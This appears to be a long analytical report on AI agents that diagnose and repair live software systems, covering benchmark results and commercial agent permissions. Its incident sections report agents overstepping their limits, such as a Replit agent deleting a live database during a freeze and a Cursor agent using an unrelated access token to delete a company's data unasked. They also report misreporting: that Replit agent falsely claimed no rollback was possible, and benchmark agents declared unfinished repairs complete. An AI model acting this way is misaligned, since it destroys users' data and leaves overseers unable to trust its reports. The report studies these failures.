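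Operations agents can't check their work as well as coding agents can. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, attribute the success of coding agents partly to tests, which make results easy to verify, and point out that a diagnosis from telemetry has no equivalent. An operations agent can see whether its explanation fits other data, as the connection arithmetic did. It can also try a repair and watch what happens, but a wrong repair may make the failure worse, so the agent can't retry as freely as it would in a sandbox.

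A wrong diagnosis can also appear correct on a live system. The shop's lunchtime traffic will drop at 14:00 whatever anyone does. An agent that restarted a server at 13:55 might conclude that the restart had fixed the checkout, which would fail again the next day.

An operations agent can diagnose a problem with read-only access, but it needs write access to fix one. In *SRE-Marathon*, some tools inspect the system, while others restart services, undo releases or change settings, and these must pass a policy check. Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do, but a heavy query can still slow down a database that is already overloaded.

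Many diagnosis experiments avoid even this risk by using recorded data. The agent runs analysis code on a copy of the telemetry or sends queries to a program that replays saved answers. Using recorded data also makes comparisons fairer, because every agent sees the same failure.

### Selected data compared with analysis code

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of text-only output with execution. It contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. In each task, the model is given a half-hour window and must identify one or more of three things: when the failure started, which component caused it and why it happened. The prompt lists the possible components and reasons, and an answer counts only if every requested part is right.

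In the two text conditions, the model received about 100,000 tokens of data and answered in one go. One used a random selection of metrics, and the other used the 53 metric types, out of 1,263, that engineers had picked because they helped find the causes. In the third condition, an agent wrote Python to search the full telemetry, read the results and decided what to examine next.

The table shows the share of failures solved. Wang, Qin and colleagues later ran the last two models on the same tasks.

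| Model | Random selection, as text | Engineers' selection, as text | Analysis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.9% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.3% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not tested | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 15.2% | 13.4% |

With analysis code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38 failures, compared with 18 from the engineers' selection, but the share of answers with at least one correct part stayed at about 17%. The code seems to have helped Claude more with completing answers it would otherwise have got partly right than with failures where it had no idea. The agent also had many steps and instructions on what order to examine the data in, so the gain doesn't come from execution alone.

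Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the original models with text and worst with code. Unlike Claude and GPT-4o, it rarely used the error message to fix its code or change its approach when the code failed. An execution tool can therefore make a model worse at a task if the model can't recover from its errors.

The two newer models did slightly worse overall with code than with the engineers' selection. Code did better on the bank's failures (17.6% to 12.5% for DeepSeek and 22.1% to 9.6% for Qwen) but worse on the other two systems. The engineers' selection also contains expert knowledge that a model wouldn't have in a real incident, when nobody yet knows which metrics matter. A random selection would be a fairer baseline, but Wang, Qin and colleagues did not rerun it.

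Their own system, EviRCA, did far better than either approach, solving 43.9% of failures with DeepSeek and 40.6% with Qwen. Ordinary code, written in advance, calculates each metric's normal range over the day and flags readings that stay outside it. It also searches traces for slow or failed calls, and logs for warning signs. The model receives a short list of suspicious components and can use a few read-only tools to look at a metric, follow the calls between services or read sample log lines. It can't write code or see the raw files.

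EviRCA's success doesn't support text-only output, because the model still queries the data. It suggests that a few well-designed queries work better than letting the model write any analysis it chooses. The gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar system, because the researchers wrote a description of each system's structure for EviRCA. The telecom score also depended heavily on some of EviRCA's components, falling by 45.1 percentage points without traces.

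Stronger models also score higher. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, three times the best score from 2025, though some of the increase may come from a different harness.

### Why more queries did not always help

A single fault disturbs many components, and the most obvious symptom often appears in a component other than the one that caused the fault. In one telecom failure, two databases showed brief spikes in connections at about 04:01, and two machines had high processor use. The cause was an overloaded container on one of those machines. EviRCA's model traced the failure to that container because the service as a whole had slowed down only at 04:19, long after the database spikes, and a neighbouring container on the same machine was healthy.

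EviRCA often failed at this kind of judgement. Among its failures with a single cause, the true component was missing from the prepared evidence in only 22.5% of cases. In another 35%, the evidence included the right component, but the model chose one with a stronger symptom. More searching might have helped in the first group, but the model needed to interpret the evidence better in the second.

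Wang, Qin and colleagues say that long loops over raw telemetry can lead a model to invent readings or the names of data fields, which seems plausible. The original OpenRCA agent used 1.2 to 1.5 million tokens per failure with DeepSeek, while EviRCA used 48,000 to 102,000. But the two systems differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from context length.

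Agents also settle on a cause too soon. Gopal and Krishnan saw the OpenRCA agent skip files and choose the first anomaly it found. In the shop, the first unusual reading was the lunchtime rise in traffic, which the checkout had handled without trouble the day before.

Gopal and Krishnan then tested how much depends on interpretation. They gave GPT-5.2 the same prepared evidence and tools for 78 failures in the online market and changed only the instructions.

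| Instructions | Failures solved |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 11 |
| No fixed procedure | 22 |
| Five-step procedure, plus rules written from the list of faults and metric names | 15 |
| Five-step procedure, plus rules written by hand | 19 |
| Five-step procedure, plus rules learned from past failures | 28 |

The five steps included an instruction to favour the anomaly that began first. With only that instruction removed, the model correctly diagnosed a net eight more failures. This gain and the one from dropping the whole procedure could both be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a rigid search order encourages the model to commit to a diagnosis early.

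The improvement from 11 to 28 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A model had written the rules, which matched patterns in the data to faults, by comparing earlier wrong answers with the known causes in a second copy of the market system that had the same layout and types of fault. A new team or a new system wouldn't have such a record of past failures. Still, the evidence was the same in every row, so the model being tested clearly had access to facts that it failed to use.

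Stronger models may not fix this by themselves. According to Gopal and Krishnan, Kim and colleagues ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found that the most common mistakes persisted across weaker and stronger models.

### Right answers without enough evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied both what agents examined and what they answered. They caused 754 faults in two demonstration applications, an 11-service shop and a 41-service train-ticket system, and saved what twelve read-only diagnostic tools returned. Each agent starts with a description of the symptoms and a list of possible answers, then chooses its own queries for up to 20 steps.

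The best of eleven models named both the component and the fault correctly in 78% of cases on the shop and 68% on the ticket system. There was no text-only condition, so these scores don't measure the value of queries. They do show where queries fell short. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults on the ticket system and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. Those were slowdowns, such as network delays, in which each service could look healthy on its own. The best model solved 29% of them. (These are all older models, and current ones may do better.)

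Models that made more queries were not more accurate. On the shop, the small model Qwen3-8B took nearly 16 steps per case, repeated 45% of its queries and solved 21% of cases, while GPT-5 took fewer than six steps and solved 68%. That comparison mostly reflects the difference between the models. But with the same model in different harnesses, token use varied widely and accuracy stayed about the same.

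For each fault, annotators with operations experience had also identified the evidence needed to justify the answer. In about 30% of its cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without seeing all of that evidence. The researchers examined 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted more than one cause. In the remaining five, it reached the answer by a sound route that the annotators had missed.

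Other diagnosis tests have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that a large share of correct answers were ungrounded in OpenRCA 2.0, which adds the steps between cause and symptom to the answer key. In an example from the original benchmark, Claude correctly named a bank server as the source of a failure but blamed packet loss when the real fault was network delay. The answer counted as correct because the question required only the component.

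Coding agents also get lucky. *DataTrace* cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing attempts, depending on the model, reached the right fix by a chaotic or unverified process. But once a fix is right, users get the same working program however the agent found it. In operations, a correct diagnosis still has to be followed by a repair, and the engineer may need evidence the agent didn't collect. An agent that stopped at "Connection pool full" could correctly report that the checkout had run out of connections, but it wouldn't know whether to restore the old limit, raise it to handle growth in traffic, or fix code that had failed to release connections after use.

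## What happens when operations agents repair live systems?

Nobody can be sure that the engineer's repair to the shop's checkout will work until someone makes it and watches the service. Researchers test whether agents can do this kind of repair by running a copy of an application, sending it artificial traffic, breaking something and letting the agent change the system while it runs.

The applications in these tests run on Kubernetes, a widely used platform that starts, restarts and moves the parts of a large application. The smallest unit it manages is a pod, usually one running copy of one service. Agents control Kubernetes mostly through its command-line tool, `kubectl`.

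None of the tests has a text-only condition, since advice alone can't restore a service. They measure how well agents use execution tools, but don't compare them with a model that writes commands for an engineer to run.

### One incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 failures. Some are ordinary, such as a service set to the wrong network port, while others start with a failing disk or involve several faults at once. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run `kubectl` commands. It submits a written diagnosis, repairs the system, and declares that it has finished.

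A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what exactly was wrong and how far the effects spread. Its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. A program, rather than a model, checks that the repair has removed the fault itself, that users' requests succeed and that the application's processes are healthy. The program does not use alerts, because an agent can sometimes clear an alert without fixing anything.

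The researchers tested each agent with and without background disturbances, such as an unrelated pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without disturbances, then the result with them. Stratus is an agent built for operations work.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
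| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly when there were disturbances. The agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating. Clark and colleagues conclude that disturbances reduce repair success less than diagnosis accuracy. This is true of three rows, but Stratus with Sonnet lost 17 points on repair and only 10 on diagnosis.

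Agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent, repair succeeded in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without knowing the cause, and sometimes it saw that the failure had persisted, formed a new explanation and tried again. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Execution therefore gives operations agents some of the feedback that tests give coding agents.

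The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lack. Without disturbances, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new kinds. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. (Claude Code's score on the new kinds rose to 48.7% when there were disturbances, which is hard to explain except by chance, so these figures are rough.)

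In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently returned errors when programs read from it. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither suggested examining the disk.

Another problem was a retry storm. A hotel-booking application received 3,000 requests a second, and its services gave up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. When the processors were briefly overloaded, calls timed out, and the added load from retries kept the processors overloaded after the original cause had ended. To understand the failure, an agent had to connect the retry settings with the shortage of capacity, but no agent identified both in any problem of this type.

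### Repairs that have to last

A service can look healthy when the agent finishes and fail again at the next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in 20 tasks. Seven use the open-source systems Saleor, for online shops, and ERPNext, for business management. The other 13 use a Slack-like workplace chat system that the researchers built with 35 application pods. Agents get narrower permissions than in *SREGym* and have an hour for each task.

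A repair must pass two sets of checks. In the outcome check, the harness stops the agent and sends fresh traffic for three minutes. The share of successful requests, the response times and the error rate must stay within limits measured on a healthy copy. In the safety check, the researchers' program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then confirms that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted and left protected data intact. For example, an agent can't pass by emptying a queue of unprocessed work or blocking the traffic that causes the errors.

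Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59% across its settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 44%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. The paper's abstract gives 64.3% for the best single configuration, but one of its figures gives 60.0%.

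The 59% average also doesn't show how often an agent could handle the same kind of incident repeatedly. From the pass rates on individual tasks, the researchers estimate that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in all three of three attempts on 41% of tasks on average, and in all five of five attempts on 33%.

The second set of checks made a large difference to the score. In total, 1,139 trials passed both sets and 1,236 passed only one. The score would have been higher if the benchmark had tested only whether service had recovered, or only whether the agent had behaved safely.

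Most agents started well, with a median time of 3.3 minutes to a first correct action. In 55% of the trials with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. In about half of the failures among them, the agent stopped before the fix had taken effect or while damage remained, such as duplicate records or a backlog of messages. In the other half, the agent broke a safety rule. For instance, some agents raised the number of database connections to a correct value and then kept raising it past the permitted maximum.

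Agents also tended to stop after fixing one of several faults. On the 12 tasks with multiple faults, they made only part of the repair in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but 15 of the 595 passed.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowing when to stop. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, and those that waited ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. This doesn't show that waiting does harm, because an agent whose repair isn't working has good reason to keep going. The researchers found the same pattern within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough data, which at least rules out differences in task difficulty as the explanation. They advise testing the repair under load and then leaving it alone.

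More reasoning helped little, if at all. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial more than doubled. The interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to 13.8 points.

A single successful test can also mislead an agent. In a variant of one ERPNext task, a hidden process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, it had tested the database in the gap before the fault returned.

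No human engineers attempted the Incident-Arena tasks, so it is unclear how far 59% falls below a professional's score. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison from another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the failures and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

### About sixty faults in one run

Real on-call engineers have to deal with overlapping problems. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian and colleagues put agents on call for a nominal 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive during the first hour at an increasing rate, with around six active at once on average and up to 11 at the peak. Each fault stays for 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. The harness starts the agent every two minutes, gives it all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, and stops it after 110 seconds. The agent has to work out which alerts belong together.

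For every fault, the score records three results as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- **a:** the agent linked at least one of the fault's alerts to the right incident.
- **b:** it named the exact service and the item responsible, such as a setting or a code change.
- **c:** it repaired the fault before the benchmark removed it.

The score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. The products mean that a diagnosis counts only if the agent also grouped the alerts correctly, and a repair counts only if it did both. Suppose that there are four faults. The agent handles one completely, groups the alerts for another and misses two. It scores 100 × (1 + 1/3) / 4 = 33.3. With one forbidden operation, the score would be 16.7.

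The researchers tested nine agents with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "runbook" that uses no model. The runbook is a fixed list of responses to alerts. It undoes the latest release when errors or delays rise, adds copies of an unavailable service, and restarts failed pods.

The table also shows service degradation, which is the number of user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number when nobody intervened. If 240 requests failed or were slow without an agent and 300 did with one, service degradation is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

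| Method | Score, Kimi | Score, Luna | Degradation, Kimi | Degradation, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 31.3 | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Runbook (no model) | 33.5 | 33.5 | 111.0% | 111.0% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 25.9 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 16.3 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 8.2 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 21.0 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| COCA | 19.6 | 28.0 | 132.3% | 87.6% |
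| Claude Code | 13.4 | 14.3 | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| Codex | 8.1 | 20.4 | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 | 8.3 | 99.7% | 92.5% |

Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3 out of 100. The runbook came second, ahead of every agent that used Luna. Keep-agent also relies on fixed rules, which it uses to group most alerts before it has a model write a diagnosis and repair plan. RAG uses the same prompt and data but leaves the grouping to the model. Using rules instead of the model for grouping raised the score by 18 points with Kimi and 23 with Luna.

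No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in this comparison. Most of the points came from grouping alerts and naming causes, so a score of 41.3 doesn't mean an agent fixed 41% of the problems. ORBIT never changed the system, yet it scored slightly higher than ReAct, which did act on it. Almost all of ORBIT's points came from ordinary code that grouped the alerts before the model saw them.

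### Did the agents make service worse?

Degradation was above the no-action level in seven of the 19 combinations of method and model (counting the runbook once), so some agents appear to have harmed the service they were supposed to repair. RAG with Kimi was the worst, at 150.5%, and OpsMem with Luna was the best, at 77.4%.

But differences of at least seven points can evidently arise without any action by the agent. ORBIT changed nothing, so its degradation should have been about 100%, yet it was 92.8% with Kimi. Tian and colleagues compared each run with a single no-action recording for the same application and schedule, and each percentage in the table averages three runs.

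Chance may account for larger differences too. OpsMem with Kimi made only five changes in three runs, yet degradation was 124.3%. Perhaps one of the five did a lot of damage, but we can't tell from the published figures. OpsMem and Claude Code with Luna had the lowest degradation but repaired no faults. They might have relieved symptoms for a while, for example by restarting services, or they might have been lucky. RAG's 150.5% is the strongest evidence of harm, though several runs of the same schedule with no action would make it more convincing.

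### Why so few faults were repaired

When agents acted, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In the Kimi runs, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on faults that nobody repaired. Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which a release pointed to a nonexistent or faulty software package. Keep-agent undid the release within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Claude Code identified the affected service, but first tried two changes to its settings and a third change that the policy check rejected. When it finally undid the release, only about two minutes remained before the fault ended, too little time for the repair to take effect.

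The timing makes repairs unusually hard. Among methods that repaired anything, the median time from the start of a fault to a confirmed repair was between 7 and 13 minutes. The faults lasted about that long, so an agent that would have restored service after 15 minutes gets no credit.

The same agents can repair a much larger share of faults when there are fewer of them. ReAct with Kimi repaired 50% of faults in short runs with five faults, 18.3% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workload, because faults in the short runs also stayed until the end, which gave the agent more time for each, and the runs differed in other ways. But it does show that 2.4% is not a good estimate of how often agents can repair an ordinary incident.

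Other features of the test limit what the scores mean. Each run had a budget of less than $8, and neither model was among the strongest available. The researchers chose sixty faults in an hour to put agents under pressure, but a real service would rarely have that many. They also wrote both the alert rules and the runbook that responds to them, which may have helped the runbook. An agent gets no credit for a correct diagnosis if the scoring program doesn't recognise its wording. The result is still a useful warning about cheap models under heavy load, where the runbook's fixed responses did better than almost every agent.

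### Undoing a failed repair

Suppose an agent tries to fix the shop's checkout by raising the connection limit from 5 to 200. The database can't serve that many connections, and other parts of the shop start to fail. If the agent then tries another fix, it has two problems to solve instead of one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restores the original state before each new attempt.

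STRATUS, the agent in the *SREGym* results, divides the work among four agents, one each for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

1. STRATUS records the current state of the system and measures how bad the failure is. The severity is a weighted sum of the number of alerts, the number of broken service guarantees and the amount of lost capacity. A complete outage counts as infinite.
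2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. No other agent may change the system during this time.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

Severity may rise temporarily during a repair. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad software update raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, where severity was 15.

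Before STRATUS changes a setting or object, it saves a copy on a stack so that it can undo changes starting with the newest. Kubernetes makes this easier because it stores a description of how the system should look and adjusts the system to match. Restoring an old description is often enough to bring back the old state. STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead.

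Chen, Pan and colleagues prove by induction that the severity after each completed or undone repair never exceeds its starting level. A successful repair doesn't raise severity, and undoing a repair returns severity to its level before that repair.

The proof depends on undo being perfect and on nothing else changing the system, and neither condition holds exactly in a real company. More customers may arrive during the repair, or an engineer may change something by hand. If a mistaken repair makes the checkout charge customers twice, restoring its settings won't refund them. The researchers acknowledge that external effects and data inside applications can need special treatment. Their guarantee also doesn't cover what users experience during the repair, when severity can rise.

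To test how much undo contributes, researchers removed parts of STRATUS and ran it with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

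STRATUS solved 2 of 13 problems with a single attempt, 3 when it retried from wherever the last attempt left the system, and 9 when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. This fits the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the chance that the next one succeeds. A failed repair left in place does reduce that chance, and undo removes it. With p = 2/13 and the ten attempts that STRATUS allows, the formula gives 81%, not far above the actual 69% with undo.

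The experiment is small, and the model was already old by 2026. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but the researchers found that in eight problems it benefited from artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected pods. Restarting pods wouldn't fix a bad setting or broken hardware.

The *SREGym* results are less clear about whether undo helps. Clark and colleagues credit undo for STRATUS's 78.5% repair rate without disturbances, the highest in their study. But Claude Code used the same model without STRATUS's undo mechanism and reached 75.6%. With disturbances, Claude Code repaired 76.3% and STRATUS 61.1%. Stronger models may reverse their own mistakes without a special mechanism. An unrelated crash may also make a good repair look bad to STRATUS, which then undoes it. Clark and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

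Evidence from real services is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, lists rollback of agents' actions among the recommended practices and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### What commercial agents may do alone

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an agent called AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent automatically starts investigating when alerted to an incident. It examines metrics, logs, traces, code changes and past releases, then proposes a cause and a repair plan.

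AWS says that before carrying out the plan, the agent shows the exact operation, the system it will affect and the steps to undo it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". After approval, the agent checks that the action is safe, runs it and confirms that the problem has gone. AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* shows that approval works through the ordinary agent loop, with the service pausing the tool call and resuming it when the person's decision arrives.

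The engineer no longer has to relay commands by hand, but still has to judge the plan, possibly in the middle of an outage.

In December 2025, AWS was advising customers to grant its DevOps agent only read-only permissions. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), created in June, provides permissions for "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes a person has authorised. Customers set the upper limit on what the agent may do. For each approved action, the agent gets only the access that operation needs, according to AWS's user guide as quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*.

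Companies can also connect the operations agent to a coding agent. In a setup described by AWS, a program sends the repair plan to Kiro CLI, an AWS coding agent, which edits the code and opens a pull request. A person only has to approve the request, and the new version then goes live automatically.

Microsoft lets customers remove even that step. Microsoft's documentation says that Azure SRE Agent can run any operation available through the command-line tool for Azure, its cloud platform. The customer chooses one of three modes:

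- **ReadOnly:** the agent inspects systems but never changes them.
- **Review:** it inspects systems freely and asks before each change.
- **Autonomous:** it makes changes without asking.

Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode and moving to Autonomous "when you're confident in the pattern". The only other limit it describes is the agent account's permissions. An agent with broad permissions in Autonomous mode could therefore restart servers, resize them or change who has access to them without anyone's approval.

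The companies' figures on results are encouraging but hard to interpret. AWS reports that Western Governors University cut its time to resolve incidents from two hours to 28 minutes, and that the restaurant-software company Zenchef traced a fault to a code change in under 30 minutes, a 75% reduction. These are AWS's own examples, with no comparison group and no count of failed repairs. They also probably reflect diagnosis more than repair, because Zenchef's figure is for finding a cause, and the university began using the agent before its preview launch, when AWS still advised giving it read-only access.

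## What harm becomes possible when a model's output is executed?

A mistake in a chat response does no damage until someone acts on it. The developer reading it may spot the mistake, ask a follow-up question, or never try the advice. When a harness runs the model's commands, a mistake can take effect within a second.

Executing a model's output leaves people little time to step in. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared, and the figures come only from the developer's account. If they are right, Claude Code deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the file names and object.

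Execution also changes how much damage one mistake can do. Engineers call everything that one command, credential or agent could damage if something went wrong its blast radius. With text-only output, the person decides which commands to run and on which machine. An agent with execution tools can reach whatever its harness gives it access to, plus anything it can open with credentials it finds.

Agents may also misjudge what they can reach. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that a person distinguishes a company's live system ("production") from its test copy ("staging") even when the same command works on both, but an agent often doesn't. Abdelwahab works for Railway, which hosts software and databases, and wrote the article after an agent deleted a Railway customer's data.

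Some of the damage is permanent. A developer can easily restore an edited file from a saved copy, but can restore a deleted database only if there is a backup that the same command couldn't reach. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone.

### How rare mistakes add up

Agents can run far more commands than people do, so even very rare mistakes become likely. Suppose that one command in 100,000 is destructive and that every command carries this risk independently. The retry formula then gives the chance that n commands include at least one destructive one:

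1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

| Commands run | Chance of at least one destructive command |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A set of 100,000 commands includes one destructive command on average. The chance of at least one is 63% rather than 100% because some sets include two or three and 37% include none.

A developer who types 50 commands a day, 250 days a year, takes eight years to reach 100,000. A hundred agents with the same error rate, each running 1,000 commands a day, reach that total in one day.

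The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and real commands don't all carry the same risk. Printing a file is nearly harmless, while most of the danger comes from a small number of commands that delete or overwrite data. Mistakes may also cluster. For example, an agent might misread which database it is connected to and send it several bad commands. If destructive commands always came in groups of ten, with the same average rate, the chance of at least one among 100,000 commands would fall to about 10%, but each accident would involve ten of them.

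A person who checked every command and caught nine out of ten destructive ones would also reduce the 63% to about 10%. But at ten seconds per command, checking 100,000 commands takes 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, so users have a strong incentive to turn the checks off.

### A freeze that didn't block anything

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to the live system. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent at the time. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which based its report largely on Lemkin's posts.

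Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which means the agent had access to the live database. Replit did not yet separate development databases from live ones automatically. The freeze evidently didn't block commands, so it protected the data only as long as the agent obeyed it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He later found that the rollback worked, as he wrote in a post quoted by the news site LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that still existed, so this second danger came from the agent's text alone.

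Replit began separating the two kinds of database, improved its rollback system, and started work on a chat-only planning mode. This mode would give users text-only output when they don't want to risk their live code.

Both sides confirm the deletion, but the reason for it is less certain. When Lemkin asked, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, and a model can write a plausible motive whether or not it matches what led to the command. The harness's log of commands would be better evidence.

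### A token in an unrelated file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of what happened can be reconstructed from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and from Abdelwahab's article, which gives the hosting company's side.

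1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with mismatched credentials.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
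4. The token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use.
5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It contained the live database, and the backups attached to the volume went with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Someone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway's API had no such delay. It was mostly meant for scripts, whose developers had decided in advance what should happen, but an agent using the API decides what to do while it is running. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

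Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, and that nothing warned him how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, a token for managing domain names could delete a company's data.

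PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. When customers arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the businesses had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

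At Replit too, the first reports made the loss look permanent when it wasn't. When collecting such accidents from news stories, it helps to check what happened a week later.

Railway confirms the delete request, the token's broad access and the lack of any delay. Only Crane describes what the agent was doing beforehand. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce them.

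A text-only model might have given the same bad advice to delete the staging volume. But the developer would have had to find the volume, and would probably have used the dashboard, which has a two-day delay. A text-only model also can't search a disk for a more powerful token.

### A live database used as a scratch copy

A developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems on its own. The accident that followed in July 2026 didn't involve a command to delete anything. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

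The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied that database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files.

The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews, and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because they weren't in the old files. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild the rest of the site's content.

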